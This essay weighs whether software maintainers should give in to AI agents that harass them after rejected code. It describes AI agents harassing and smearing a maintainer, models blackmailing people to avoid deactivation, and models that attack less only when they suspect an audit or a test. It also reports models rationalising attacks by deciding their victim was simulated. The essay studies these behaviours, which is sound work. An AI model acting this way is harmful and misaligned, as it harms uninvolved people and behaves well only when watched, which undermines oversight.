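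On several tasks, versions from later in the run sided more with the grader. They broke promises to be honest when they believed the grader cared more about finishing the task. A model like that might be polite to a maintainer when it thought the grader valued politeness, but harass him if it thought only the merge counted. Its beliefs about the grader would matter more than whether harassment had ever won it a concession.

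The researchers changed the models' conduct by training them on documents about what others wanted, without rewarding the conduct itself. In principle, public accounts of maintainers giving in could affect a model in the same way. But the researchers wrote a collection of documents for this purpose, while a single GitHub discussion would be a tiny part of the text a company trains a model on.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that something similar caused the July incident. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, models treated the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation, although Mythos 5 had come out in June of that year. They hypothesise that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them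 finish the task, but they could not test this because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

### How many later incidents make yielding the worse choice

Even a weak influence on each agent could matter to a maintainer if it reaches enough agents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a maintainer would spend 2 hours tidying up and merging mediocre code if he yielded, and 10 hours if he resisted, mostly on the quarrel that follows. Each later incident takes 5 hours.

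Yielding saves 8 hours today. Since 8 divided by 5 is 1.6, firmness is cheaper once yielding causes more than 1.6 extra incidents.

| Who learns from the concession | Extra incidents if he yields | Total cost of yielding | Total cost of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated agent whose memory is wiped | 0 | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| One agent that keeps a note and returns once because of it | 1 | 7 hours | 10 hours |
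| 200 agents, each one percentage point likelier to press | 2 | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| 1,000 agents, each one percentage point likelier to press | 10 | 52 hours | 10 hours |

With 200 agents, yielding becomes the worse choice if it makes each of them 0.8 percentage points more likely to press. With 1,000, an increase of 0.16 points is enough. No maintainer could notice a change that small from his own experience, so he can't rely on what seemed to happen after he last gave in.

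Only incidents that the concession causes belong in this calculation. If 20 agents would have attacked him anyway, their attacks make his year worse but don't affect the choice. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so the concession might cause no extra incidents most of the time and a great many occasionally. The average could still be two, and as long as he cares about the average, the unevenness doesn't matter.

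The result changes if some of the later incidents fall on other people. Suppose yielding to the 200 agents causes two extra incidents, but one of them hits a different project. Yielding then takes 7 hours of the maintainer's time, compared with 10 for resisting, so he is better off giving in. Across both projects, however, yielding takes 12 hours, 2 more than resisting.

The 10-hour figure for resisting may also be too high. If the maintainer can refuse in two sentences, ignore the replies and spend only 3 hours in total, yielding saves him just 1 hour. Firmness then takes less time overall if yielding causes more than one extra incident for every five concessions.

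### Whether the risk of being caught deters agents

The case against appeasement assumes that agents apply less pressure when they expect it to leave them worse off. Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which language models from several companies, placed in invented scenarios, blackmailed people who could decide whether to deactivate them. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used such tests to see whether the prospect of an audit would discourage the harmful behaviour.

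The researchers tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1 with a system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, that stated the probability of an audit as 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the probability came up more often in the models' written reasoning.

The models may have weighed the chance of being caught, as a human blackmailer might. Or the mention of an audit may have made the scenario look like a test, where they had been trained to behave well. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a condition in which they told the models that the scenario was an evaluation of their behaviour. Opus 4 hardly changed, so recognising a test can't explain much of its response to audits. Sonnet 4 behaved about as well as it did under a high probability of an audit, so its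 results fit either explanation. R1 improved somewhat.

The researchers told the models that harmful behaviour would lead to layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but the rate of harmful behaviour did not reliably fall. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 likewise kept attacking after the edits had made clear that the maintainer was real. So a maintainer probably shouldn't expect to stop an agent by telling it how much its attack hurts him. A credible statement that somebody will review the agent's conduct may work better.

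The experiment does not show how a maintainer could make such a statement. The researchers wrote theirs into the agent's instructions, which only the operator can do in real use. A maintainer could put a notice in the project's rules for contributors, but an agent may give less weight to text from a stranger. The three models are also from 2025. Lynch and colleagues say Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so newer models may have less of this behaviour to deter.

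### Why newer models attacked less in the replays

Newer models did much better than Mythos 5 on simulations of the July incident too, beginning the attack between 0% and 13% of the time in Anthropic's replays. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new scenarios, each a simulated hacking challenge that began with a summary of failed attempts. They measured how often eight models then attacked an uninvolved outsider, such as by sending malicious code to a maintainer.

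| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
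| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

The models' reasons for not attacking are at least as informative as their attack rates. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to open an email or GitHub account. The researchers warn that these three could attack more often where attacking is easier. A maintainer's refusal to merge is one of those barriers, and a concession removes it. GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

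According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as intended. The later Anthropic models considered this much more often.

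This evidence doesn't rule out either explanation, and both may be partly right. If AISI's worry is correct, the newer models' restraint resembles the response to audits, in that they behave better when they think someone is checking. A maintainer would benefit only if the agent had the same suspicion during real work. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use. That figure covers a different company's models and a somewhat different suspicion, but it suggests that such restraint could be rare outside tests.

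A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may become more careful or less. It may find an attack acceptable because it believes nobody real can be hurt, or it may refrain because it believes someone is grading its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. That 32% is hard to interpret, because Astra might behave better or worse with a maintainer it took to be real.

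### What happens after a threat succeeds

None of these experiments gave an agent a concession and watched what it did next. Research on threats between language models comes closer, but it mostly measures whether a threat works the first time.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one agent to coerce the other and gave it tools to impose penalties. Negotiations that ended without a deal largely offset the gains from coercion. This fits the idea that an agent gains little from threats if the other side can leave without a deal. But each negotiation was independent of the others, so the result doesn't show whether an agent that won by threats would threaten more next time.

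Crisis simulations have similar limits. Smith and colleagues cite studies by Rivera and colleagues (2024) and Payne (2026) in which models playing war games made threats and acted on them. These studies make it plausible that a language model would carry out a threat, but they don't show how the models would have reacted if their opponents had conceded.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) studied pairs of agents, running on the same model, in strategic games where they could apologise and, in one experiment, transfer penalty points as compensation. The researchers measured what the agents did immediately afterwards, and proposed longer interactions to find out whether cooperation lasts. Compensation also differs from appeasement, because an agent compensates another to make up for something it did, while an appeaser gives something up to end an attack.

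No published experiment appears to vary whether a target concedes or refuses and then measure how much the agent escalates later. The central claim against appeasement is therefore untested for AI agents. Evidence supports parts of it, namely that agents act on what their records contain, that training can teach them to break their rules, and that some respond to the chance of an audit. It is still possible that an agent usually stops applying pressure after a concession.

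The replay test that could separate the deterrence model from the spiral model would fill much of this gap if the simulated maintainer gave in to half the attacks and a different maintainer then refused the same agent. Some agents would continue in the same session, some would start a new session with their memory file, and some would start a new session with no record of the first. If only the agents with a record of the concession became more aggressive, that record would be responsible. If the agents without a record also became more aggressive, the experiment would be flawed.

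A large effect would be easy to detect. If a concession raised the share of agents that attack the next maintainer from 10% to 30%, about 60 runs in each group would probably reveal it. The small effects in the break-even example are much harder to detect. Researchers would need about 8,000 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% at the usual standard of statistical significance, while AISI's replays used 225 runs per model.

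## Policies of never giving in to threats

A maintainer who expects only one threat in his life has no later challengers to discourage, so he has no reputational reason to refuse. But he may have another reason, because an agent that attacks only people it expects to give in will leave him alone if it can tell that he would refuse.

A policy of never giving in can require the worse response to every threat that is made. In the earlier example, yielding took a maintainer 2 hours and resisting took 10, so yielding saves him 8 hours once an attack has started. But if he always reasons that way, any agent that can follow his reasoning can predict that attacking him will work. If he would always refuse, and agents can predict that, he may never have to spend the 10 hours.

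### The blackmail problem

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) described a precise version of this problem, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) used it to compare theories of rational choice. A blackmailer has information that, if published, would do $1,000,000 of damage to her victim and the same to herself. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program herself once it is running. She wants the money but doesn't want the information published, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Her predictions are always right. The question is whether a victim who receives the blackmail letter should pay.

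Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. The victim can't undo the fact that the program is running, so she compares losing $1,000 if she pays with losing $1,000,000 if she doesn't, and pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw this. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, also recommends paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory instead. Someone who follows it considers what would happen if her way of deciding led to each answer, including how the blackmailer's prediction would change. If her reasoning leads her to pay, the blackmailer foresees it and she loses $1,000, but if it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer foresees that and never starts the program. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

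This is strange advice for someone who already has the letter, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it sounds odd. They argue that a perfect predictor would never have sent the letter to someone who would refuse. Real blackmailers make mistakes, so how good the advice is depends on how often people who refuse get a letter anyway.

| Chance that someone who would refuse is blackmailed anyway | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying |
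|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of functional decision theory still refuses if the chance of being blackmailed despite refusing is 0.09%, but pays if it is 0.11%. (The paper prints 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the two policies break even at 0.1%.) The last row could describe a world in which one blackmailer in a hundred writes to everybody without predicting how they will respond. Refusing then loses ten times as much as paying. The theory supports a rule of never giving in to threats only if threateners almost never bother people who refuse, or if the threatened harm isn't much larger than the demand.

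The two theories disagree only about a victim who already has the letter and has not bound herself to refuse. Before any letter arrives, a follower of causal decision theory would willingly accept a loss to bind herself, because her commitment can still affect what the blackmailer does. Maintainers can avoid most of that dispute by adopting a policy before anybody attacks them. Making it binding is harder, because a tired maintainer can always merge the code. A project could require a colleague to approve any change of mind after an attack, so that the person under pressure cannot concede alone.

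The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that in a single encounter, a threatener has no reason to carry out a threat after the target refuses if doing so would leave the threatener worse off. The blackmailer in the problem gets around this by using a program she cannot stop. An AI agent hardly needs such a program, since it loses almost nothing by publishing a hostile post. A line such as "Don't stand down" in its instructions may commit it anyway. A maintainer therefore shouldn't assume that an agent's threat is a bluff.

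### How an agent could predict a refusal

An agent that remembers nothing can still predict how a maintainer will respond to a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model of a person to be as simple as notes on scratch paper, and a published policy or a few old threads in which the maintainer refused can serve as those notes.

The maintainer's willingness to refuse can protect him only if the agent predicts what he would do, rather than what maintainers in general would do. A published policy gives the agent information about him in particular.

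A useful policy would be short and appear where agents look before they open a request. It might read: "We judge code on its merits. Posts, emails and extra accounts will not change a decision. If you think a review contains an error, point to the error." The last sentence gives an agent with a real complaint something to do other than attack. Whether such a notice would reduce attacks is unknown.

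A maintainer could publish a policy of never giving in to threats and still give in whenever an attack became unpleasant. This bluff would work on an agent that had read only the policy, because it would expect a refusal. But merges on GitHub are public, so after one visible exception, an agent that checked the old threads would have good reason to ignore the policy.

### Agents that press regardless

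Refusing to give in does not deter an agent that would attack regardless of how it expected its target to respond. A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post about bargaining, compares such an opponent to a boulder. A follower of functional decision theory gets out of a boulder's way, because her willingness to move doesn't affect how many boulders come down the hill.

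A maintainer will probably face some agents that attack whatever his policy is and others that attack only if they expect him to yield. Suppose 100 agents a year would attack him if he were known to yield, and each attack would take 2 hours of his time, for a total of 200 hours. If he is known to refuse, some agents stay away, but each remaining attack takes 10 hours. Refusing then saves him time only if fewer than 20 agents still attack, which means his policy must deter more than 80% of them. If he can refuse briefly and spend only 3 hours on each attack, he saves time even if 66 agents still attack. Since he has little control over how agents respond, he may save more time by keeping the disputes short than by trying to deter more agents.

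These figures assume that the code is harmless, which it wasn't in July.

A target can also give in to threats some of the time, but rarely enough that the threatener doesn't gain on average. This avoids some of the harm from opponents that don't respond to incentives, without rewarding those that do. With the chain-store payoffs, the defender could yield to just under half of all challenges. Against agents that lose almost nothing when a threat fails, the defender could hardly ever yield, so this policy is nearly the same as never giving in.

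It is unclear how many AI agents act the same way whatever response they expect. Some models in the audit experiments did not, since they behaved better when they expected their conduct to be checked. MJ Rathbun is harder to classify because there is no sign that it tried to work out whether Shambaugh would give in.

### Telling a threat from a fair demand

A person who refuses everything that comes with a condition can't bargain, and loses deals that would have helped both sides. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion encourages other people to extort, while successful bargaining doesn't encourage anyone to do harm.

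A useful way to tell a threat from a statement of plans is to ask whether the other party would follow through even with no hope of changing the decision. A contributor may say that if the maintainers reject her feature, she will make her own copy of the project and add it there. She is only telling them her plans, because she wants the feature and would probably do that anyway. An agent that promises to publish an article about the maintainer's character gains nothing unless the article changes his mind or frightens somebody else.

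Threats can be harder to identify in security research. A researcher who finds a flaw may give the maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. The researcher would usually publish anyway to help users protect themselves, so the delay is a favour to the maintainers, even though the deadline looks like a threat and publication could hurt the project. An agent that found a real flaw and demanded that the maintainers merge its unrelated code in return for silence would be extorting them.

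The test also needs a baseline for how the parties would treat each other if nobody were applying pressure. The matplotlib maintainers' baseline was that a human had to understand any new code. In its posts, MJ Rathbun treated the rejection as prejudice, as if the baseline were that authorship shouldn't matter. Its instructions told it not to let anyone bully or intimidate it, so in effect it had a policy of never giving in to threats, with a baseline under which Shambaugh was the aggressor.

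### The race to commit first

Targets and threateners each gain by committing first, targets to refusing threats and threateners to carrying them out. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered agents that look only at the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how the situation arose. He called them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them.

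When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can control the other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other no sensible choice but to swerve. Committing first means committing before learning that the other side has, so both drivers may throw out their wheels. Each side benefits from committing before it has thought the matter through, but if both do so, they crash.

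In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation working to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in their demands before either learns that the demands total 120%.

In Kokotajlo's own example, two AIs separately commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying by different rules for a fair split. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose they must share 10 hours of computing time, and the first can use all of it but the second can use only 5 hours. The Nash solution gives them 5 hours each, while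 the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 6 hours 40 minutes and the second 3 hours 20 minutes. If the first AI uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and asks for 6 hours, it is asking for less than its own rule allows, but the second AI counts the demand as bullying, and both are then committed to a fight.

It isn't clear that smart agents would avoid this. One argument that they would is that nobody would commit to threatening an opponent whose policy makes threats unprofitable. In the discussion below its agenda, CLR answers that the threatener may have committed earlier, when it expected the opponent to have a different policy. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offered a solution in April 2025, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw four days later. However, Kokotajlo described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and they rest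 on thought experiments about AIs that can bind themselves much more firmly than people can.

A maintainer is in a better position than either driver in a game of chicken. The code stays out unless he acts, so he need not rush to commit to anything. The line "Don't stand down" in SOUL.md was a crude commitment, and whoever wrote it probably knew nothing about matplotlib's rules. If an agent with that instruction meets a maintainer who never reopens requests under pressure, neither will back down, and the maintainer will lose an evening and perhaps be smeared. The outcome could be worse if he had also committed to retaliate and the agent had committed to answer every retaliation. He is safer committing in advance only to how he will decide about the code.

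### Deciding on the merits

An agent can exploit a policy of rejecting whatever someone demands under threat. To keep a rival's code out of a project, it could attack the maintainer in the rival's name. The maintainer would then reject good code, and the agent would have controlled his decision just as much as if he had given in to a threat.

The maintainer can avoid this by judging each request on its merits. He adopts firmness in advance and applies it to every request, so he neither rewards the pressure nor penalises the code for it. He can still block an account for its conduct, as long as he would block any account that behaved that way.

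The policy has several advantages over a simple rule against giving in. He doesn't need to classify each message as a threat, an offer or a complaint, because he can consider any reasons it contains and ignore the rest. He also doesn't need to agree with the agent about what is fair, since his only baseline is his own usual practice. If he mistakes an angry beginner for a hostile agent, he does the beginner little harm. And an agent that understands the policy can predict that an attack will gain it nothing, whichever way he would have decided.

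The policy's main weakness is that it removes the reward for attacking without adding a penalty. An agent that loses nothing by attacking may still think an attack is worth trying if it sees even a small chance that the maintainer will break his own rule.

The policy is hardest to defend when the threatened harm is severe. Suppose an agent has obtained a maintainer's medical records and threatens to publish them unless he merges a harmless change. Merging would take him 2 hours, and publication would be as bad for him as losing 2,000 hours, the same ratio as in the blackmail problem. A policy of refusing benefits him only if it makes such threats at least a thousand times rarer, and no volunteer can count on so large a reduction.

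The project could make an exception for severe threats, but publishing it would show attackers how severe a threat has to be, and keeping it secret would protect the policy only until somebody used the exception. A better compromise may be to merge the harmless change, get help, and reverse the merge as soon as the threatened person is safe. If agents came to expect the reversal, they would gain little from the threat. But merging code that might be malicious would be reckless, because it could reach users before anyone removed it.

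### Surrogate goals

Even if the target has a good policy, someone may still carry out a threat against it. Surrogate goals are meant to make such threats harmless. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann gave the first public account in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still hand over the money, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a useless ball of platinum and Alice stays alive.

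For this to work, Bob must believe that Alice cares about the sphere. The new goal must not distract her from her ordinary life, which is why Baumann chose an object that nobody would make by accident. Threatening the sphere must also be about as attractive to Bob as threatening her life. If it is much less attractive, he will keep threatening her life, and if it is much more attractive, she will get more threats and lose more money. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that usually neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

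Baumann also worried about policies that make threateners worse off, including a firm commitment never to give in. A threatener might punish someone for adopting such a policy to discourage others from doing the same. A well-chosen surrogate goal leaves the threatener's prospects unchanged, so he has no such reason to punish someone for adopting one.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalized surrogate goals for people who send representatives, such as AI agents, to play a game for them. They asked whether the people could agree on instructions guaranteed to make at least one of them better off and nobody worse off, without estimating how the representatives would play. They called this a safe Pareto improvement. They found examples, but also proved that under some assumptions finding one is NP-complete,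 which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every large game.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. The players agree to play a symbolic "token" game and commit to real actions and payments that depend on its result.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
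|---|---|---|
| Both dare | -9 and -9 | -2 and -2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The extra value comes from an action the second player would normally never choose, which is to concede completely, giving the first player 8 and himself 0. If the first player dares and the second swerves in the token game, the second concedes completely in the real game, and the first gives him 3 of the 8. If both dare in the token game, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the real crash, and otherwise both swerve.

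Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, which leaves the incentives unchanged. In both games, for instance, a player does equally well by daring or swerving if the other player swerves five times out of six. So the players should make the same choices as before, and whatever they choose, neither ends up worse off. They also don't have to agree on who would have won the original game. Disagreement about that usually prevents a deal when each expects the other to swerve.

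The players need to be able to make binding commitments and payments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes another approach, in which each party submits a computer program to act for it. The programs bargain as they otherwise would. If that leads to a conflict, they propose outcomes that are better for both parties and accept one if their proposals match.

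CLR's agenda raises a problem with all such schemes. If a crash does less damage, a player may make bolder demands from the start, as a driver with good insurance may take more risks. The other player should then join the scheme only if he can be sure that it hasn't raised those demands. How to assure him of that is an open question.

These ideas suit AI agents that bargain for someone else better than they suit a maintainer defending himself. He can't make himself care about platinum spheres, and he has no practical way to sign a binding agreement with an anonymous account. An agent that lashes out because its code was rejected may also not be choosing between possible threats. But a maintainer who has his own AI agent to handle requests could give it a surrogate goal.

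### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wanted a model to give in to a threat to burn $100 exactly as often as to a threat to spend $100 on harming its user.

The researchers built 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a place in its business directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much money as the rumours would cost the company. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model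 gave in.

They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. In another, the model first decided whether the message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then answered the rewritten message in a fresh session that mentioned neither surrogate goals nor burning money. A variant used a model with extra training for the rewriting step. The last trained GPT-3.5 directly to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones, using about two thirds of the scenarios for training and the rest for testing.

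Direct training matched the model's normal responses best, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The change was about 9 points for the directly trained models and more than 10 for the simple prompt when the models answered without reasoning first. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method often failed because the model refused to rewrite the threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

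In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. That would have made the experiment trivial, so the researchers changed the instructions to get more varied answers. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one involving pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones until the researchers told them not to. A model that does this would be poorly suited to protecting a software project.

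The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might follow the simple prompt better. A more serious limitation is that no threatener took part. The researchers tested whether a model would treat the two kinds of threat alike, which is necessary for a surrogate goal to work. They didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning its own money. An agent like MJ Rathbun would have to learn of the goal before it attacked and prefer the harmless threat to a blog post that takes it almost no effort.

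## What research on human trolls and harassers shows about replying, ignoring and giving in

The usual advice to people under attack online is "Don't feed the trolls". A troll is someone who provokes people or disrupts a discussion, and feeding one means replying. Geek Feminism's *Online harassment as a daily hazard* (2011) suggests that the advice began on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, where people were calling each other trolls by 1992.

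The advice to ignore trolls assumes that they want a reaction and will leave if they don't get one. This is a claim about a kind of learning that psychologists have studied since the 1930s, mostly in animals. Their results support part of the advice, but also suggest that a target who ignores an attack for a while and then gives in may do worse than one who gives in at the start.

### Why an occasional reward is hard to undo

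A reinforcer is a consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent, such as food given to a hungry rat when it presses a lever. If a target's anger is a reinforcer for a troll, each angry reply makes another provocation more likely. The behaviour normally fades once the reinforcer stops coming, a process psychologists call extinction.

Some evidence suggests that anger rewards trolls. *Don't Feed the Trolls* (2021), a guide for public figures from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the psychologists Naomi Craker and Evita March (2016) found that trolls enjoy upsetting people. This doesn't show that trolls stop when people ignore them, because somebody who enjoys it may just try harder.

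Extinction also takes longer if the reward used to come only some of the time. *Affective–associative two-process theory* calls this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. One explanation is that animals respond to the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. A rat that got food for every press has missed a reward after one empty press, while a rat that got food for one press in ten has to press about ten times before it has missed one.

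The same calculation applies to someone who sends hostile messages and sometimes gets a reply. The table shows how many messages in a row must go unanswered before a silence that long would have less than a 5% chance of happening at the old reply rate.

| Share of messages that used to get a reply | Unanswered messages needed |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| Half | 5 |
| One in ten | 29 |
| One in fifty | 149 |

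The security consultant Gavin de Becker makes the same point about harassing phone calls. According to Geek Feminism's summary of his advice, returning the fiftieth call teaches the caller that it takes fifty calls to get a response. The table shows the logic but can't predict what a particular harasser will do, especially since *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* reports that researchers have tested the effect mainly in animals.

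When a behaviour stops being rewarded, it sometimes surges before it fades. Psychologists call this an extinction burst, and it could explain why some people find that ignoring a troll makes things worse. Bursts seem to be less common than many people assume. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (Lerman and Iwata, 1995) found them in 24% of 113 sets of data in which extinction was used as a treatment. The figure was 36% where extinction was the only treatment and 12% where therapists combined it with something else. Bursts also occurred in 24% of a more recent sample of 108 clinical cases.

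These figures depend on what counts as a burst. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* points out that Lerman and Iwata required the behaviour to rise above its highest level while it was still rewarded. Someone who had sent between 5 and 20 messages a day while getting replies would have to send more than 20 to meet that definition. Lerman and Iwata also counted only how often the behaviour occurred, so they would have missed a change in kind, such as a move from insults to threats, which a target may fear more.

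Still, a surge in roughly a quarter of cases is a poor reason to keep rewarding bad behaviour. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* argues that therapists who avoid extinction on principle may withhold a treatment that works, and that rewarding better behaviour often isn't enough while the bad behaviour is still rewarded. The 12% figure is some evidence for combining extinction with rewards for better behaviour. A maintainer who did this would ignore the attack but tell the contributor what kind of request he would accept.

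*Shaping the extinction burst* (2026), an experiment with rats, is the study most relevant to a target who holds out and then yields. Twenty rats received three food pellets for every response, and then the researchers repeatedly cut off the food. The rats kept producing bursts of responses in later rounds if a burst brought the food back, but the bursts gradually died out if they brought nothing.

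A maintainer who ignores ten hostile posts and gives way after the eleventh has rewarded the surge. If he was going to give way anyway, doing so after the first post would probably have done less harm, because the contributor would not yet have learned that persistence works. The rat study used only twenty animals, which is a small basis for advice about people, but its result fits what happened when governments granted autonomy to separatists only after a war. Maintainers are better off deciding before a surge whether they can endure it without giving way.

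MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh does not appear to be an extinction burst, because extinction requires an earlier reward. The agent attacked after a single refusal from a project that, as far as anyone knows, had never accepted anything from it.

### What happened to people who got down-votes

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) tested the theory on people, using 42 million comments and 140 million votes from CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site allkpop. If up-votes are rewards and down-votes are punishments, people who get down-votes should write better comments or fewer of them.

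People who get down-votes tend to write worse comments in the first place. To allow for this, the researchers trained a program to predict from a comment's text alone what share of its votes would be up-votes. They then matched pairs of comments that the program rated as equally good, although readers had received one well and the other badly. On CNN they found 35,640 such pairs whose writers also had similar histories, and they looked at each writer's next three comments.

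People's comments got worse after a bad reception, while a good reception made no consistent difference to quality. People then posted about 30% more often than before if their comments had been received badly, 20% more often if they had been received well, and 15% less often if they had received no votes. Those who had a bad reception also down-voted other users more in the following week. Cheng and colleagues suggested that ignoring bad behaviour might work better than punishing it.

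This is the best large-scale evidence here for ignoring trolls, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted a comment as badly received if its share of up-votes was in the bottom quarter for that site. Breitbart readers mostly gave up-votes, so a comment there could count as badly received even with 95% up-votes. Few people would feel punished by that, and most of these comments were surely not harassment.

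Silence is also hard to study this way, because nobody assigned it at random. A comment that gets no votes may have come late in a dying discussion, when its author was losing interest anyway. The program's ratings were only loosely related to the votes, so some of the matched comments probably weren't equally good.

Even if silence makes people post less, it affects other users as well as trolls. The users who got no feedback were the most likely to leave the site. A software project that answered nobody would lose beginners as well as trolls.

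### How ordinary people come to troll

Erin Buckels and colleagues linked trolling to sadism in 2014, and other researchers have also looked for its cause in trolls' personalities. If only cruel people trolled, a maintainer's wording of a refusal would matter little. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) tested whether being in a bad mood and seeing others troll could make ordinary people do it.

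The researchers paid 667 people to take a short quiz and then comment on a news article. Some got an easy quiz and averaged 11.2 correct answers out of 15. The others got a quiz so hard that they averaged 1.9, and then learned that they had done worse than average. The article argued that women should vote for Hillary Clinton. Some groups saw three insulting comments at the top of the thread, and others saw mild ones. Two experts then judged which of the participants' own comments were trolling, without knowing which group had written them.

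Trolling made up 35% of what people wrote after an easy quiz and mild comments, and 68% after a hard quiz and insulting comments. The hard quiz or the insults alone raised the share to just under half.

The 35% is high because the experts' broad definition included sarcasm and remarks unrelated to the article. So the experiment shows how easily people become unpleasant, but not that a hard quiz could turn anyone into a persistent harasser.

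The researchers found a similar pattern in 16.5 million real comments on CNN. People with no earlier record of abuse wrote 26% of the comments that other users flagged. After a first flagged comment, a user was about twice as likely to have the next one flagged as a similar user whose comment had not been flagged, even in an unrelated discussion (4.6% against 2.1%). The risk was highest when the user posted again within five minutes, and fell with longer gaps. That may be because people calm down, although people with more self-control may also wait longer.

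A refusal can put a contributor in the same bad mood as failing a quiz, and an irritable comment from another maintainer can set a bad example. Maintainers therefore have good reason to refuse politely, remove insults early and perhaps lock a heated discussion for an hour. They can do all of this without changing their decision about the code.

### Replies that reduced abuse

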